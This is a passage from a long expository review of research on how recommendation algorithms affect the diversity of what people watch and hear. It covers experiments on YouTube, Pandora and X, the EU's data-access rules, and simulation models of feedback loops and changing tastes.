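The experiment also ended before Netflix published its test of GenPage, and it covered only upgrades to the older design, in which separate models choose the rows and the titles. A generative system might continue the shift towards mid-sized titles or reverse it. GenPage's use of plot and cast information could let niche titles gain sooner, because it reduces the need for viewing data, but its popularity prior works against them. Wang and colleagues tried five versions that differed partly in the strength of this prior, and all five raised engagement by similar amounts. Netflix may therefore be able to recommend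 obscure titles somewhat more without losing viewers, although engagement figures alone cannot show how each version changed the spread of viewing across titles.

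## YouTube-style experiments and the limits of short studies

Netflix could run its test for 60 days because it controls its own recommender. Outside researchers rarely control one, so Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and recruited people to use it. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments they ran between 2021 and 2024 with 8,883 people in the United States. The videos were about politics, and the researchers mainly tested whether a filter bubble changes people's opinions. They also measured how recommendations change what people choose to watch, which matters for any kind of video.

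### Twenty-three minutes on a copy of YouTube

In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later they watched a video on the same subject, chose the next one from four recommendations, and continued for up to five videos. They could skip ahead after 30 seconds. The videos and recommendations came from YouTube, but the researchers adjusted the political mix:

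- A balanced list had two videos from the same political side as the last one and two from the other side.
- A slanted list had three from the same side and one from the other.

Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with a randomly chosen video. People watched for 23 minutes on average and then answered the questions again.

Compared with balanced lists, the slanted lists raised the liberal share of videos watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives.

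Someone choosing at random from slanted lists would also have watched more from one side. After a liberal first video, a random chooser has a 75% chance of picking another liberal video. Picking a conservative video makes the next list lean conservative, so the chance of a liberal video falls towards 50%, to 62.5% for the second choice, 56.3% for the third and 53.1% for the fourth. The average is about 62%, 12 points more than with balanced lists. The conservatives' viewing therefore shifted about as much as the change in lists would shift a random chooser's, and the liberals' shifted half as much. With either kind of list, both groups chose 4 to 5 points more videos from their own side than they would have at random.

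Opinions hardly changed in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, who scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Nearly all the differences between slanted and balanced lists were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 further in a conservative direction and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so a large effect from one session is unlikely. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage, and sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than those that did not.

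Liu and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out effects from long-term exposure" or effects on "small vulnerable subsets of users". Their sessions were long by the standards of the field. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. But half an hour of YouTube a day adds up to more than 900 hours in five years.

### One reading, three futures

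Suppose a recommender reduces the diversity of what people watch by 0.2% a week, and each week's loss applies to whatever diversity remains. The loss after t weeks is:

Loss = 1 − 0.998ᵗ

That gives 0.4% after two weeks and about 41% after five years. Now suppose instead that the loss can never exceed 1%, and that each week it covers 22.5% of the remaining distance to that limit:

Loss = 1% × (1 − 0.775ᵗ)

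This also gives 0.4% after two weeks. Third, people may be reacting to something new, in which case the loss might reach 0.4% after two weeks and then halve every two weeks as the novelty wears off.

| Time | Loss keeps compounding | Loss levels off at 1% | Loss fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 8 weeks | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| 26 weeks | 5.1% | 1.0% | About 0 |
| 1 year | 9.9% | 1.0% | About 0 |
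| 5 years | 41% | 1.0% | About 0 |

A two-week test can't rule out five years of steady compounding, though that is an extreme assumption because people get bored and look for something else. A larger sample would estimate the 0.4% loss more precisely but wouldn't show whether it compounds or levels off. Checking after one week would hardly help, because the loss would be 0.20% if it compounds and 0.23% if it levels off.

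Most academic experiments would miss a loss of 0.4% altogether. Suppose people vary so much that the standard deviation of their diversity is half the average. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

n = 2 × (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.004)² = 245,000

None of Liu and colleagues' experiments had more than 3,000 people, and the researchers had trouble recruiting even that many for such a long task. A study of this size could therefore find "no detectable effect" but miss a weekly loss that would matter a great deal if it continued for years.

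### Pandora's 21-month experiment

The best evidence on how slowly people respond to a change comes from advertising. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed an experiment on almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, an American internet radio service. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to groups that heard different numbers of ads, and kept each person in the same group from June 2014 to April 2016. The groups ranged from about 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour.

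The effect of extra ads on listening grew for a year and mostly leveled off after 12 to 15 months. A 10% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.2% at first and by about 0.7% at the end. Goli and colleagues conclude that a test of a month or two could have understated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

They suggest that the delay occurs because people need time to notice a subtle change and because listening to a service is a habit that weakens slowly. Both reasons could apply to recommendations. A slightly narrower playlist is probably harder to notice than an extra ad, and someone who gradually stops hearing jazz may take months to lose interest in it. Researchers have modeled how tastes change in this way, but short experiments usually treat tastes as fixed.

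The comparison is limited because almost nobody wants more ads, whereas many people may be happy with narrower recommendations. Pandora also measured how much people listened, not how varied their listening was. The experiment shows that the full effect of a change to a listening service can take more than a year to appear, but it doesn't show how long an effect on diversity would take.

Different outcomes can also settle at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. As in the earlier experiment, the effect of ads on listening took more than a year to stabilise, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. A test that ended once the effect on subscriptions had stabilised would have been too short to measure the full effect on listening.

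Some effects shrink with time instead. People who joined Spotify heard more artists, but the increase halved after the first two weeks. The effects of Spotify's podcast trial faded once the personalised row was gone. There is no general rule for predicting a two-year effect from a two-week result.

Long experiments lose participants, a problem that short ones mostly avoid. About 40% of the long-run fall in listening on Pandora came from people who did not listen at all in the final month. Such departures could distort a measure of diversity. Suppose a service has 50 listeners who each play 20 artists and 50 who each play 10, for an average of 15. If 20 of those who play 10 artists leave, the average among the remaining listeners rises to 16.25, although none of them has changed what they play. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting how many people left each group and what they used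 to play.

### What a small test leaves out

Even a long experiment can miss effects that appear only when a whole service changes. Some of these effects arise because a recommender learns from its users. Liu and colleagues' copy of YouTube based its recommendations on the last video a person watched, not on their earlier viewing history, and participants' behavior could not retrain the model.

Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) came closer to a real feedback loop in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users to install a browser extension for a month. In the first week, the extension only recorded what people saw and watched. For the next two weeks, it also played videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab for one randomly chosen group, so YouTube treated those videos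 as part of each person's viewing history.

YouTube recommended more news to this group, and people watched more of it, even after the extension stopped playing videos. The news they saw was also more politically varied. Yu and colleagues found that recommendations and viewing each influenced the other over time, but the effect of recommendations on viewing was stronger. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, people's viewing changed but their political attitudes did not.

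The lasting effect makes accumulation more plausible, because a real recommender carries the results of one week into the next. But 2,142 people could not noticeably change the model YouTube trains on everyone's data. Company tests have a similar limitation. If 1% of users get a new recommender and the company trains it on everybody's logs, 99% of its training data come from people who never used it. After a full launch, it would learn mainly from choices it had influenced.

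Users also influence one another. Suppose a new recommender leads to 10 extra plays of an obscure band per 1,000 users, and each extra play leads on average to half a play by a friend. If everyone has the new recommender, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which approaches 20. In a test on 1% of users, nearly all those friends are outside the test group, so the group shows only about 10 extra plays, half of the full effect. Word of mouth could spread plays across more titles or concentrate them on a few, so it isn't obvious whether the test would overstate or understate the effect on diversity.

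Producers respond even more slowly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they held the supply of videos largely fixed, although video makers react to incentives. A film can take years to make, so a studio that changes its plans because of a new recommender will not release the results within a 60-day test. If half of all users keep the old recommender, producers see the combined audience of both groups. Both groups then get the same new films, so comparing the groups cannot show how the recommender affected what studios made.

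### The accounts that people kept following on X

An algorithm's effects can also persist after people stop using it. In 2023 users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the experiment.

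About three quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 standard deviations | No significant change |
| Views on policy and current events | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No significant change |
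| People following any conservative account | +3.7 percentage points | No significant change |

Gauthier and colleagues argue that the accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people followed those activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. To check this, the researchers collected the posts that each person's chronological feed would have contained at the end of the experiment. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had been switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

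This is good evidence that the algorithm changed what people would see if they turned it off. It is weaker evidence of how long the change lasts, because no participant used the algorithm during the experiment and then gave it up. The researchers infer that the change lasts from a separate group, who had used the algorithmic feed for an unknown time beforehand and whose follows and views did not change when they left it. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from that group in other ways. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits made little difference, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits could explain some of the asymmetry.

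The 3.7-point rise is also based on only 556 people who shared their account names, so it amounts to about ten more people who followed a conservative account.

If the explanation is right, removing a recommender is a poor way to find out what it has done. Guess and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes when they switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, but by then people had spent years following accounts that the algorithms had shown them. Studies of music and film have the same problem. Someone who has saved 200 recommended songs to a personal playlist will keep playing them if the recommender disappears.

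In the X experiment, the median post in the algorithmic feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Some of those likes exist only because the algorithm had already promoted the posts, but a gap this large suggests that X's algorithm directs attention to posts that are already popular.

Switching the algorithm on changed people's views on current issues but not their party loyalties. In a University of St.Gallen statement, the researchers suggest that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted. Tastes could work similarly. A recommender might change what someone plays tonight long before it changes whether they consider themselves a jazz fan.

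### Longer tests and other designs

The simplest improvement would be to extend Netflix's holdback design from 60 days to a year or more. Pandora's experiment shows that a company can run a test that long with millions of people. Pandora also added new listeners to every group as they joined, so the results include people who had never experienced a different number of ads on the service.

Keeping the groups different is difficult. Pandora changed the ads only in its mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening, and it did not always have a suitable ad to play. It planned to give the highest group four times as many ads as the lowest, but that group heard only 84% more. People who use a television, a phone and a shared family account could similarly reduce the difference between groups in a recommendation experiment.

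A frozen recommender also goes out of date. If it was last trained in January, it has no data on songs released in June, so after a year its users may have a narrower choice for that reason alone. The company could keep the old design but retrain it on current data, which would include choices made under the new recommender. Training each version only on its own users' data would avoid this and give the clearest comparison, but a group of 1% of users would provide far less training data and might get worse recommendations as a result.

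To capture word of mouth, a company could randomise whole regions instead of individuals. Most people's friends would then have the same recommender, and local musicians would face an audience that used only one system. The difficulty is that there are few regions. Suppose a company divides 50 regions equally between two recommenders, and changes in average diversity vary between regions with a standard deviation of 2%. The standard error of the comparison is:

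2% × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57%

The company could reliably detect only differences of about 2.8 × 0.57% = 1.6% or more. In the earlier example, it would detect the compounding loss after about eight weeks but would probably miss the loss that levels off at 1%, however long it waited. Adding millions of users within the same regions would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from differences between regions. Goli and colleagues note that geographic tests had the same problem in older media. A regional test would also reveal little about film studios that sell worldwide, since no single region has much influence on what they make.

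A faster approach is to predict the long-run effect from a measure that changes quickly. Suppose past records show that each extra genre people try in their first month is associated with two extra genres a year later. If a new recommender gets people to try one more genre in a month, the company might predict two more after a year. But if the service plays the new genre automatically, people may never return to it. The prediction works only if the early change causes the later one and the new recommender has no other important effect on the outcome.

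Such a prediction can get the direction of an effect wrong. Goli and colleagues compared the Pandora experiment with standard analyses of ordinary records, some of which suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions. In the experiment, more ads increased them, because some people paid to avoid the ads. A company therefore needs at least a few long experiments to find out which early signs it can trust. The X results suggest that followed artists and saved songs are worth testing as early signs, since they continue to affect what people hear.

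Researchers can also ask people to donate their data, either by sharing their account histories or by installing software that records what they see. Account histories can go back many years, and one person can donate records from several services, which no single company could supply. But of the 4,965 people who completed the X experiment, only 599 (12%) ran the extension that recorded their feeds at the end, and 48% provided account names that the researchers could use. People who share their data may be more curious, more trusting or more in need of the money than those who refuse.

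Donated histories also have the self-selection problems of the MovieLens and Spotify records. Yu and colleagues avoided these problems by combining donation with an experiment. A similar extension could run for a year, but researchers could still test only changes they can make from outside the platform.

### Europe's data-access law

The companies have the longest records and the results of their own tests, and outsiders have lost some of their access. X withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

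Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act is supposed to help by requiring online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month to give researchers access to data. It covers public data, such as posts, and Article 40(4) adds data that only the company holds. Researchers have been able to request this non-public data, including data on how recommendation systems work, since the end of October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025).

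Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act had produced no data for researchers by mid-September 2026. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in May that researchers had filed almost 50 requests but had not yet obtained access through any of them. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a September 16 talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reports that regulators had still not approved any requests.

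In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), one team describes how its request for TikTok data was rejected. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator, which decides because TikTok's European base is in Ireland, turned the request down on February 19, 2026. The application failed on five of seven criteria, including proof that the team's members qualified as vetted researchers and clear enough evidence that they were independent of commercial interests. Two of the team had previously taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so less experienced applicants may find it harder.

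In an earlier post, Bruns cites a tracker, based on researchers' own reports, in which X rejected about three quarters of applications for access to public data and TikTok approved about three quarters. Public data can show which videos are popular, but not which ones a platform recommended to whom.

Researchers may also find it difficult to request data on cultural diversity, because they can use Article 40(4) only to study "systemic risks" in the EU. The risks listed in *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors, but not a loss of variety in music or film. A researcher could argue that this loss affects a fundamental right such as freedom of expression, but would have to persuade a regulator.

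The law also does not cover some of the most important companies. It applies to YouTube and TikTok, which host what users upload. Netflix chooses its own catalogue, so it does not count as an online platform under the law. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, so researchers who meet the same conditions could now try to request data on what people ask it to recommend and what it suggests.

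Peers also notes that the largest platforms must offer a version of their recommender that does not use personal profiles. Comparing people who choose it with people who don't would have the same self-selection problem as the MovieLens comparison.

Records of the companies' own randomised tests would be much more useful. Researchers asked for them when the EU was working out the access rules, according to Bruns's notes. If a platform has already kept a random group of users on an older recommender for a year, its logs contain most of what an outsider would need to measure individual diversity, similarity between users and aggregate diversity over that year.

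## Models of feedback loops and changing tastes

Outside researchers cannot yet get several years of randomised data from a platform, so many of them simulate users and run a recommender on those instead. They can then run the same users through the same two years with and without the recommender, keeping everything else the same, which no company could do with real people.

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce an effect. For example, Fleder and Hosanagar's two-product model showed that a recommender can turn a small lead into a large one even if nobody's tastes change. But real people may not behave as a simulation assumes. If a model assumes that people usually repeat their past choices, its simulated users will end up with narrow histories whatever they are recommended. It therefore helps to check what happens in each model when nobody follows the recommendations.

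### Repeated retraining

Many later simulations build on *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, in which Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items every round. Each user chooses one item per round based on how much they expect to like it and its rank in the list of recommendations. The model divides an item's appeal by its rank to the power of 0.8, so the second item has to be 1.7 times as appealing as the first to be chosen, and the tenth 6.3 times as appealing.

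The researchers compared algorithms trained once with versions retrained every round on everything users had chosen so far. Retraining made users' choices more alike without a matching gain in how much they liked what they chose. *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a software tool for simulations of this kind, explains that the increase in similarity is measured against ideal recommendations, so it goes beyond what matching each user's real tastes would produce. The increase was greatest among the users who benefited least from the system.

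The missing gain is less surprising given that Chaney and colleagues assumed that users already know, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it. Someone who ignored the list would nearly always pick one of the best items available, so recommendations could help very little and could easily distract. Real listeners know much less about songs they have never heard.

Greater overlap between users doesn't show whether each person's range has changed. The two parts of Anwar and colleagues' filter-bubble ratio, the variance between users and the variance within each user's viewing, measure these changes separately. If one viewer watches films at positions 2 and 4 on the genre scale and another watches films at 6 and 8, their averages are 3 and 7. The variance between them is then 4, and the variance within each person's viewing is 1.

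| Films watched | Variance between viewers | Variance within each viewer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4; 6 and 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 and 5; 5 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 and 3.5; 6.5 and 7.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 16 |

In the middle row, the viewers have become more alike, but neither one's range has narrowed. In the bottom row, each viewer's range has narrowed, but the two are as far apart as before. When Anwar and colleagues simulated ordinary recommenders based on past behaviour, users' averages moved closer together, while the range of what each user consumed changed little.

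### Two simulated years on Amazon and Last.fm

Barlacchi and colleagues made their simulation more realistic by starting it from people's real purchase and listening histories. The purchases were from Amazon, shared with researchers by volunteers in the United States, and the listening records were from the music site Last.fm. After removing people with too few active months, they had 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 Last.fm listeners. They tested eight recommenders, none of them built on a language model.

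The first six months of real data set up each recommender. The simulation then ran for 24 months, and on each day every simulated person made as many choices as the real person had made on that date. For each choice, the model works as follows:

- With a probability equal to the adoption rate, the person picks from a list of 20 recommended items. Items with higher scores are more likely to be picked.
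- Otherwise, the person picks from a list of items they might think of unaided. Of these, 40% are the most popular items that month, 40% are the ones the person has consumed most often, and 20% are random items the person has never tried.

At the end of each month, the simulation retrains the recommender on the simulated choices and also updates the unaided lists. The researchers ran the simulation with adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

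On Amazon, most recommenders concentrated purchases more as adoption increased. SpectralCF had the largest effect, raising the collective Gini from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The average overlap between shoppers more than doubled with SpectralCF and two other recommenders, BPR and DCN-V2. Raising SpectralCF's adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86.4%.

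On Last.fm, the collective Gini coefficient changed little, and no recommender increased the overlap between listeners by more than about 15%. The biggest artists gained plays from existing listeners but attracted almost no new ones.

The figure of 0.95 is a poor guide to what a good recommender would do. Before the simulation began, SpectralCF recommended only 1.7% of the 1,448 items, or about 25, across all Amazon shoppers. If shoppers bought only those 25 items, in equal amounts, the Gini would be 1 − 25/1,448 = 0.98. DCN-V2 and BPR, which also concentrated purchases sharply, recommended 4.1% and 7.5% of the items, while the other five recommenders each recommended between 39% and 71%. So the narrow range of initial recommendations probably explains much of the concentration two years later. SpectralCF was also only the fifth most accurate of the eight on Amazon, so a shop would have had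 little reason to choose it.

In an earlier version of the study, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used a larger sample of the Amazon shoppers and found that SpectralCF increased the overlap between them only moderately. LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular items, increased the overlap the most, by 110%. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in that version, reduced the overlap by up to 33% and left purchases about as spread out at full adoption as at none. These results are another reason for caution, because the sample and the tuning seem to matter as much as the type of algorithm.

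The Amazon "items" also appear to be kinds of product, such as coffee or vitamins, rather than individual products, so the results don't show whether recommendations moved people from one brand of coffee to another. The Last.fm items are artists, which are closer to what matters for culture.

### The same narrowing without recommendations

In their 2026 study, Barlacchi and colleagues found that individual diversity fell steadily over time at every adoption rate. Shoppers and listeners who followed recommendations more often generally had more even consumption at the end of the two years, as the diversity paradox would predict, but the researchers call this apparent gain "illusory" and conclude that the feedback loop narrows what people consume.

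That conclusion does not follow, because one of the adoption rates is zero. At that rate, according to the 2025 version, the recommender has no influence on what users choose. If the diversity of their choices also falls, the recommender is not necessarily the cause.

Suppose the average individual Gini rises over two years from 0.40 to 0.60 when nobody follows recommendations, and from 0.30 to 0.50 when everyone does. (These numbers are invented, but they match the pattern in the study, where higher adoption gave a lower starting point and a similar rise.) Individual consumption becomes more uneven by 0.20 in both cases, so within the model something other than the recommendations causes the narrowing. People who follow recommendations still end up with more varied consumption than they would have had otherwise, with an average Gini of 0.50 instead of 0.60.

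One possible reason is the way the study measures diversity. Its formula uses the number of times someone has consumed each item in their whole history, which suggests that the monthly figures are cumulative. A cumulative Gini can rise even when behaviour stays exactly the same. Take a listener who plays one favourite artist five times a month and also tries five new artists once each:

| After | Plays of the favourite | Other artists, one play each | Cumulative Gini |
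|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 2 months | 10 | 10 | 0.41 |
| 24 months | 120 | 120 | 0.49 |

This person has discovered 120 artists without ever changing their habits, but the cumulative Gini shows a steady loss of diversity. A Gini computed separately for each month would stay at 0.33. The cumulative Gini also rises quickly at first and then levels off, the same shape that Barlacchi and colleagues found on Last.fm. The researchers could settle the question by reporting separate monthly figures and the number of different items each person consumes.

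The rule for unaided choice is another possible reason. Items that are already popular, or that the person has already consumed often, make up 80% of the unaided list. The choice within the list depends on a score for each item:

V = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + noise

Here s is the item's popularity among all users, and λ sets the size of a small bonus for rare items. G is the person's own Gini, so popularity matters more to people whose consumption is already uneven. The person's average number of interactions, c, is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the choice. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to exp(V/τ), where τ reflects how much the person explored in the real data.

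This score doesn't include a person's liking for particular items. A jazz fan and a metal fan with the same G and τ would give any artist the same score, apart from noise, and their tastes would matter only through the artists they had played before. The score also creates its own feedback loop. If τ is 1 and we ignore noise and the rarity bonus, a person with a G of 0.3 is 10^0.3 ≈ 2 times as likely to choose an item with a popularity of 99 as one with a popularity of 9. If their G rises to 0.6, they are 10^0.6 ≈ 4 times as likely to choose the more popular item, which can make their consumption even more uneven.

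Even at zero adoption, then, the simulated shoppers are choosing from something like a best-seller list combined with a "buy again" page. That may describe how people shop for coffee, but it fits how they find music much less well because it leaves out friends, radio and reviews. Comparing the simulated purchases with what the same people really bought in those 24 months could test the rule, although Amazon's own recommendations would have influenced some of the real purchases.

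The results on concentration are more reliable. On Amazon, purchases became concentrated faster at higher adoption rates, and the overlap between shoppers was also higher. Measurement and the unaided rule affect every group, so they cannot easily explain a difference between groups. Both effects also slowed over the two years, which suggests that concentration would stabilize at a high level.

### When interest runs away and when it settles

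Tastes are fixed in Chaney and colleagues' model and almost absent from Barlacchi and colleagues'. In reality, people can come to like what they hear often, so a recommender might change tastes as well as choices. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied when this process runs out of control. Their simplest rule describes how a person's interest in one item changes each time the system shows it:

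next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

A positive number means the person likes the item, and a negative number means they dislike it. The long-run outcome depends on k.

- If k is above 0, interest runs away. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, someone who starts at 1 reaches about 117 after 50 showings, and someone who starts at −1 reaches −117. A mild liking and a mild dislike both become extreme.
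- If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. With k = −0.2 and b = 0.4, it settles at 2. After ten showings, someone who started at 1 is at 1.89, and someone who started at 5 is at 2.32.
- If k is below −2, interest swings back and forth by larger and larger amounts.

The outcome therefore depends on whether exposure strengthens an interest or pulls it back towards a normal level, and simulations cannot show which is true of real people. Jiang and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies when interest is measured on a limited scale, which is more realistic than letting it grow to infinity. A runaway interest then moves ever closer to the maximum or minimum of the scale.

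They also prove a more general result for interests that change partly at random. Suppose a person who likes an item always has some chance of liking it more, and a person who dislikes it always has some chance of disliking it more. Then interest will eventually pass any limit if the system keeps showing the item forever, because a long enough run of changes in one direction is always possible and will happen given unlimited time.

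The result doesn't show how long that takes. Suppose a run long enough to make someone's interest extreme has a 1% chance of happening in any 100 showings. The chance that it has not happened after 1,000 showings is then 0.99^10, or about 90%. Someone could use the service for years without reaching the extreme that the theorem guarantees. The proof also covers only items that the system keeps showing indefinitely, so a service could avoid the problem by limiting how often it shows each item.

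Jiang and colleagues then simulated how different recommenders affect the speed of the drift. In each of 5,000 rounds, the recommender chose five items from 100. A click changed the person's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and ignoring the item changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. A recommender that knew the person's current interests perfectly caused faster drift than two standard algorithms that had to learn them by trial and error. Random recommendations caused the slowest drift, but interests still moved. In this model, whether tastes change at all depends on the person's psychology, and the recommender controls only the speed.

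A growing catalogue can stop the drift, but only if the system recommends the new items. When new items kept arriving, interests stabilised under an algorithm that always tried unseen items first. The perfectly informed recommender kept recommending old favourites however fast the catalogue grew. This matters for music and video services, which constantly add new material but may rarely show it.

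The model treats every item as independent, so a user's growing interest in bebop has no effect on their interest in swing. It also treats every user as independent and does not measure whether people become more alike. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) extends the analysis to people whose interests also shift at random, and notes that researchers still don't fully understand when these loops arise.

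Other models take their rules from psychology. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models (2022)* includes mere exposure, the tendency to like things more because they are familiar. In its simulations, stronger mere exposure increased engagement, especially when the recommender concentrated on the items it scored highest. Engagement can therefore rise because a system has changed people's tastes rather than because it serves their existing tastes better. The paper also models surprise. An unexpectedly good item increases a person's liking, but their expectations then rise until it no longer surprises them, and a slight disappointment can start to reverse the change. Tastes that work this way are less likely to keep shifting in the same direction.

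### Knight's model of familiarity and boredom

Samsun Knight published a model in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026 in which accurate recommendations can leave people less satisfied. Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* that the model assumes enjoyment follows an inverted U. People need to hear an unfamiliar style several times before they appreciate it, but they tire of it if they hear it too often. The platform measures only engagement, which depends on both how good something is and how familiar it is.

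Knight describes two mistakes a platform can make. It may understand that familiarity affects taste but judge its recommendations too soon for a new taste to develop. Or it may treat engagement as a fixed measure of quality and overlook the effect of its own past recommendations.

A small example shows how this can happen. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Knight's article. A listener's enjoyment of a style depends on how familiar it is:

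| Familiarity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Each month the service plays either pop or jazz. The listener's familiarity starts at 2 for pop and 0 for jazz. Familiarity with the style played rises by 1, up to a maximum of 4. Familiarity with the other style falls by 1 if it is above 2, because the listener gets a rest from it, and otherwise stays the same.

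A perfectly accurate service that looks only one month ahead always plays the style the listener would enjoy more that month. Suppose an otherwise identical service makes one mistake and plays jazz in the second month.

| Month | No mistakes | One mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pop, 8 | Pop, 8 |
| 2 | Pop, 6 | Jazz, 2 |
| 3 | Pop, 4 | Pop, 8 |
| 4 | Pop, 4 | Pop, 6 |
| 5 | Pop, 4 | Jazz, 5 |
| 6 | Pop, 4 | Jazz, 8 |
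| 7 to 12 | Pop, 4 each month | Pop and jazz in turn, 8 each month |
| Total | 54 | 85 |

The accurate service chooses the better genre every month. By the third month the listener is tired of pop but would enjoy unfamiliar jazz even less, so pop is still the better choice for that month. The other service's mistake leaves the listener familiar enough with jazz for that service to choose it once pop becomes stale. A two-month test would still favour the accurate service, by 14 points to 10. The totals are equal after three months, and the service that made the mistake has the higher total only after that.

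Most of the gain comes from the new taste. If the listener could never learn to like jazz and it always scored 2, the mistake would raise the total only from 54 to 56. That small rise would come from the month's rest, which makes pop enjoyable again. The result also depends on boredom. If enjoyment stayed at 8 however familiar a style became, the accurate service would score 96 and the mistake would lower that total by 6 points.

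Knight's model applies the same logic more generally. According to *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026), a platform that mistakes familiarity for quality eventually stops exploring. It can also get stuck switching between two poor options. It plays a good item until people tire of it, and plays a worse one just often enough to confirm that it is worse, without learning that people would enjoy the good item again after a rest. Its predictions remain correct because its own behaviour produces the data that support them. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium.

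In the model, a moderate amount of prediction error improves long-run satisfaction because listeners get a break from their favourites and hear unfamiliar styles. Too much error reduces satisfaction because the recommendations no longer match what people like. A platform could get the same benefit without errors by exploring on purpose or by tracking how familiar each listener is with each style.

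The two models seem to disagree about noise. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, adding a little randomness to the perfectly informed recommender made tastes drift faster, and only larger amounts slowed the drift. But much of the difference comes from what each model counts as a good outcome. Jiang and colleagues measure how far people move from their original interests, while Knight measures how much they enjoy what they hear. If a listener discovers jazz by accident and grows to love it, Jiang and colleagues' model would count that as drift, while Knight's would count it as a benefit. Anyone using either model to judge a real recommender must first decide whether a change in taste is harmful.

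Knight and Jiang and colleagues agree more closely about large catalogues. Knight finds that a bigger catalogue makes the problem worse, because the platform can rotate among many familiar items while good unfamiliar ones stay hidden. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a bigger catalogue also sped up the drift under a perfectly informed recommender, but slowed it under algorithms that explore.

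### How well Knight's model fits the real world

Knight's main historical example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the best-selling genre in the United States. He argues that an algorithm testing early hip-hop on fans of disco and funk would have recorded low engagement and stopped promoting it. This is possible, but a personalised recommender does not have to please the average listener. It could have detected that some young listeners loved the music at once and recommended it to others like them, without waiting for radio stations to play it. Knight's model addresses the harder question of whether it would have gone on to reach people who disliked hip-hop at first.

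Knight also points to superhero films, none of which took more than $700 million worldwide in 2025. He attributes this to audiences having seen too many, but weaker films or changes in cinemagoing could produce the same result. Salvador (2026) stresses in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that the model is theoretical and uses no data on subscribers to Netflix, Spotify or any other service.

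The model covers the range of what one person enjoys and does not imply that people become more alike. If the service in the example kept one listener on pop and another on metal, their listening habits would be narrow but would not overlap. People would become more alike only if the most familiar styles were the same for everyone, as they might be for listeners who grew up with the same radio stations.

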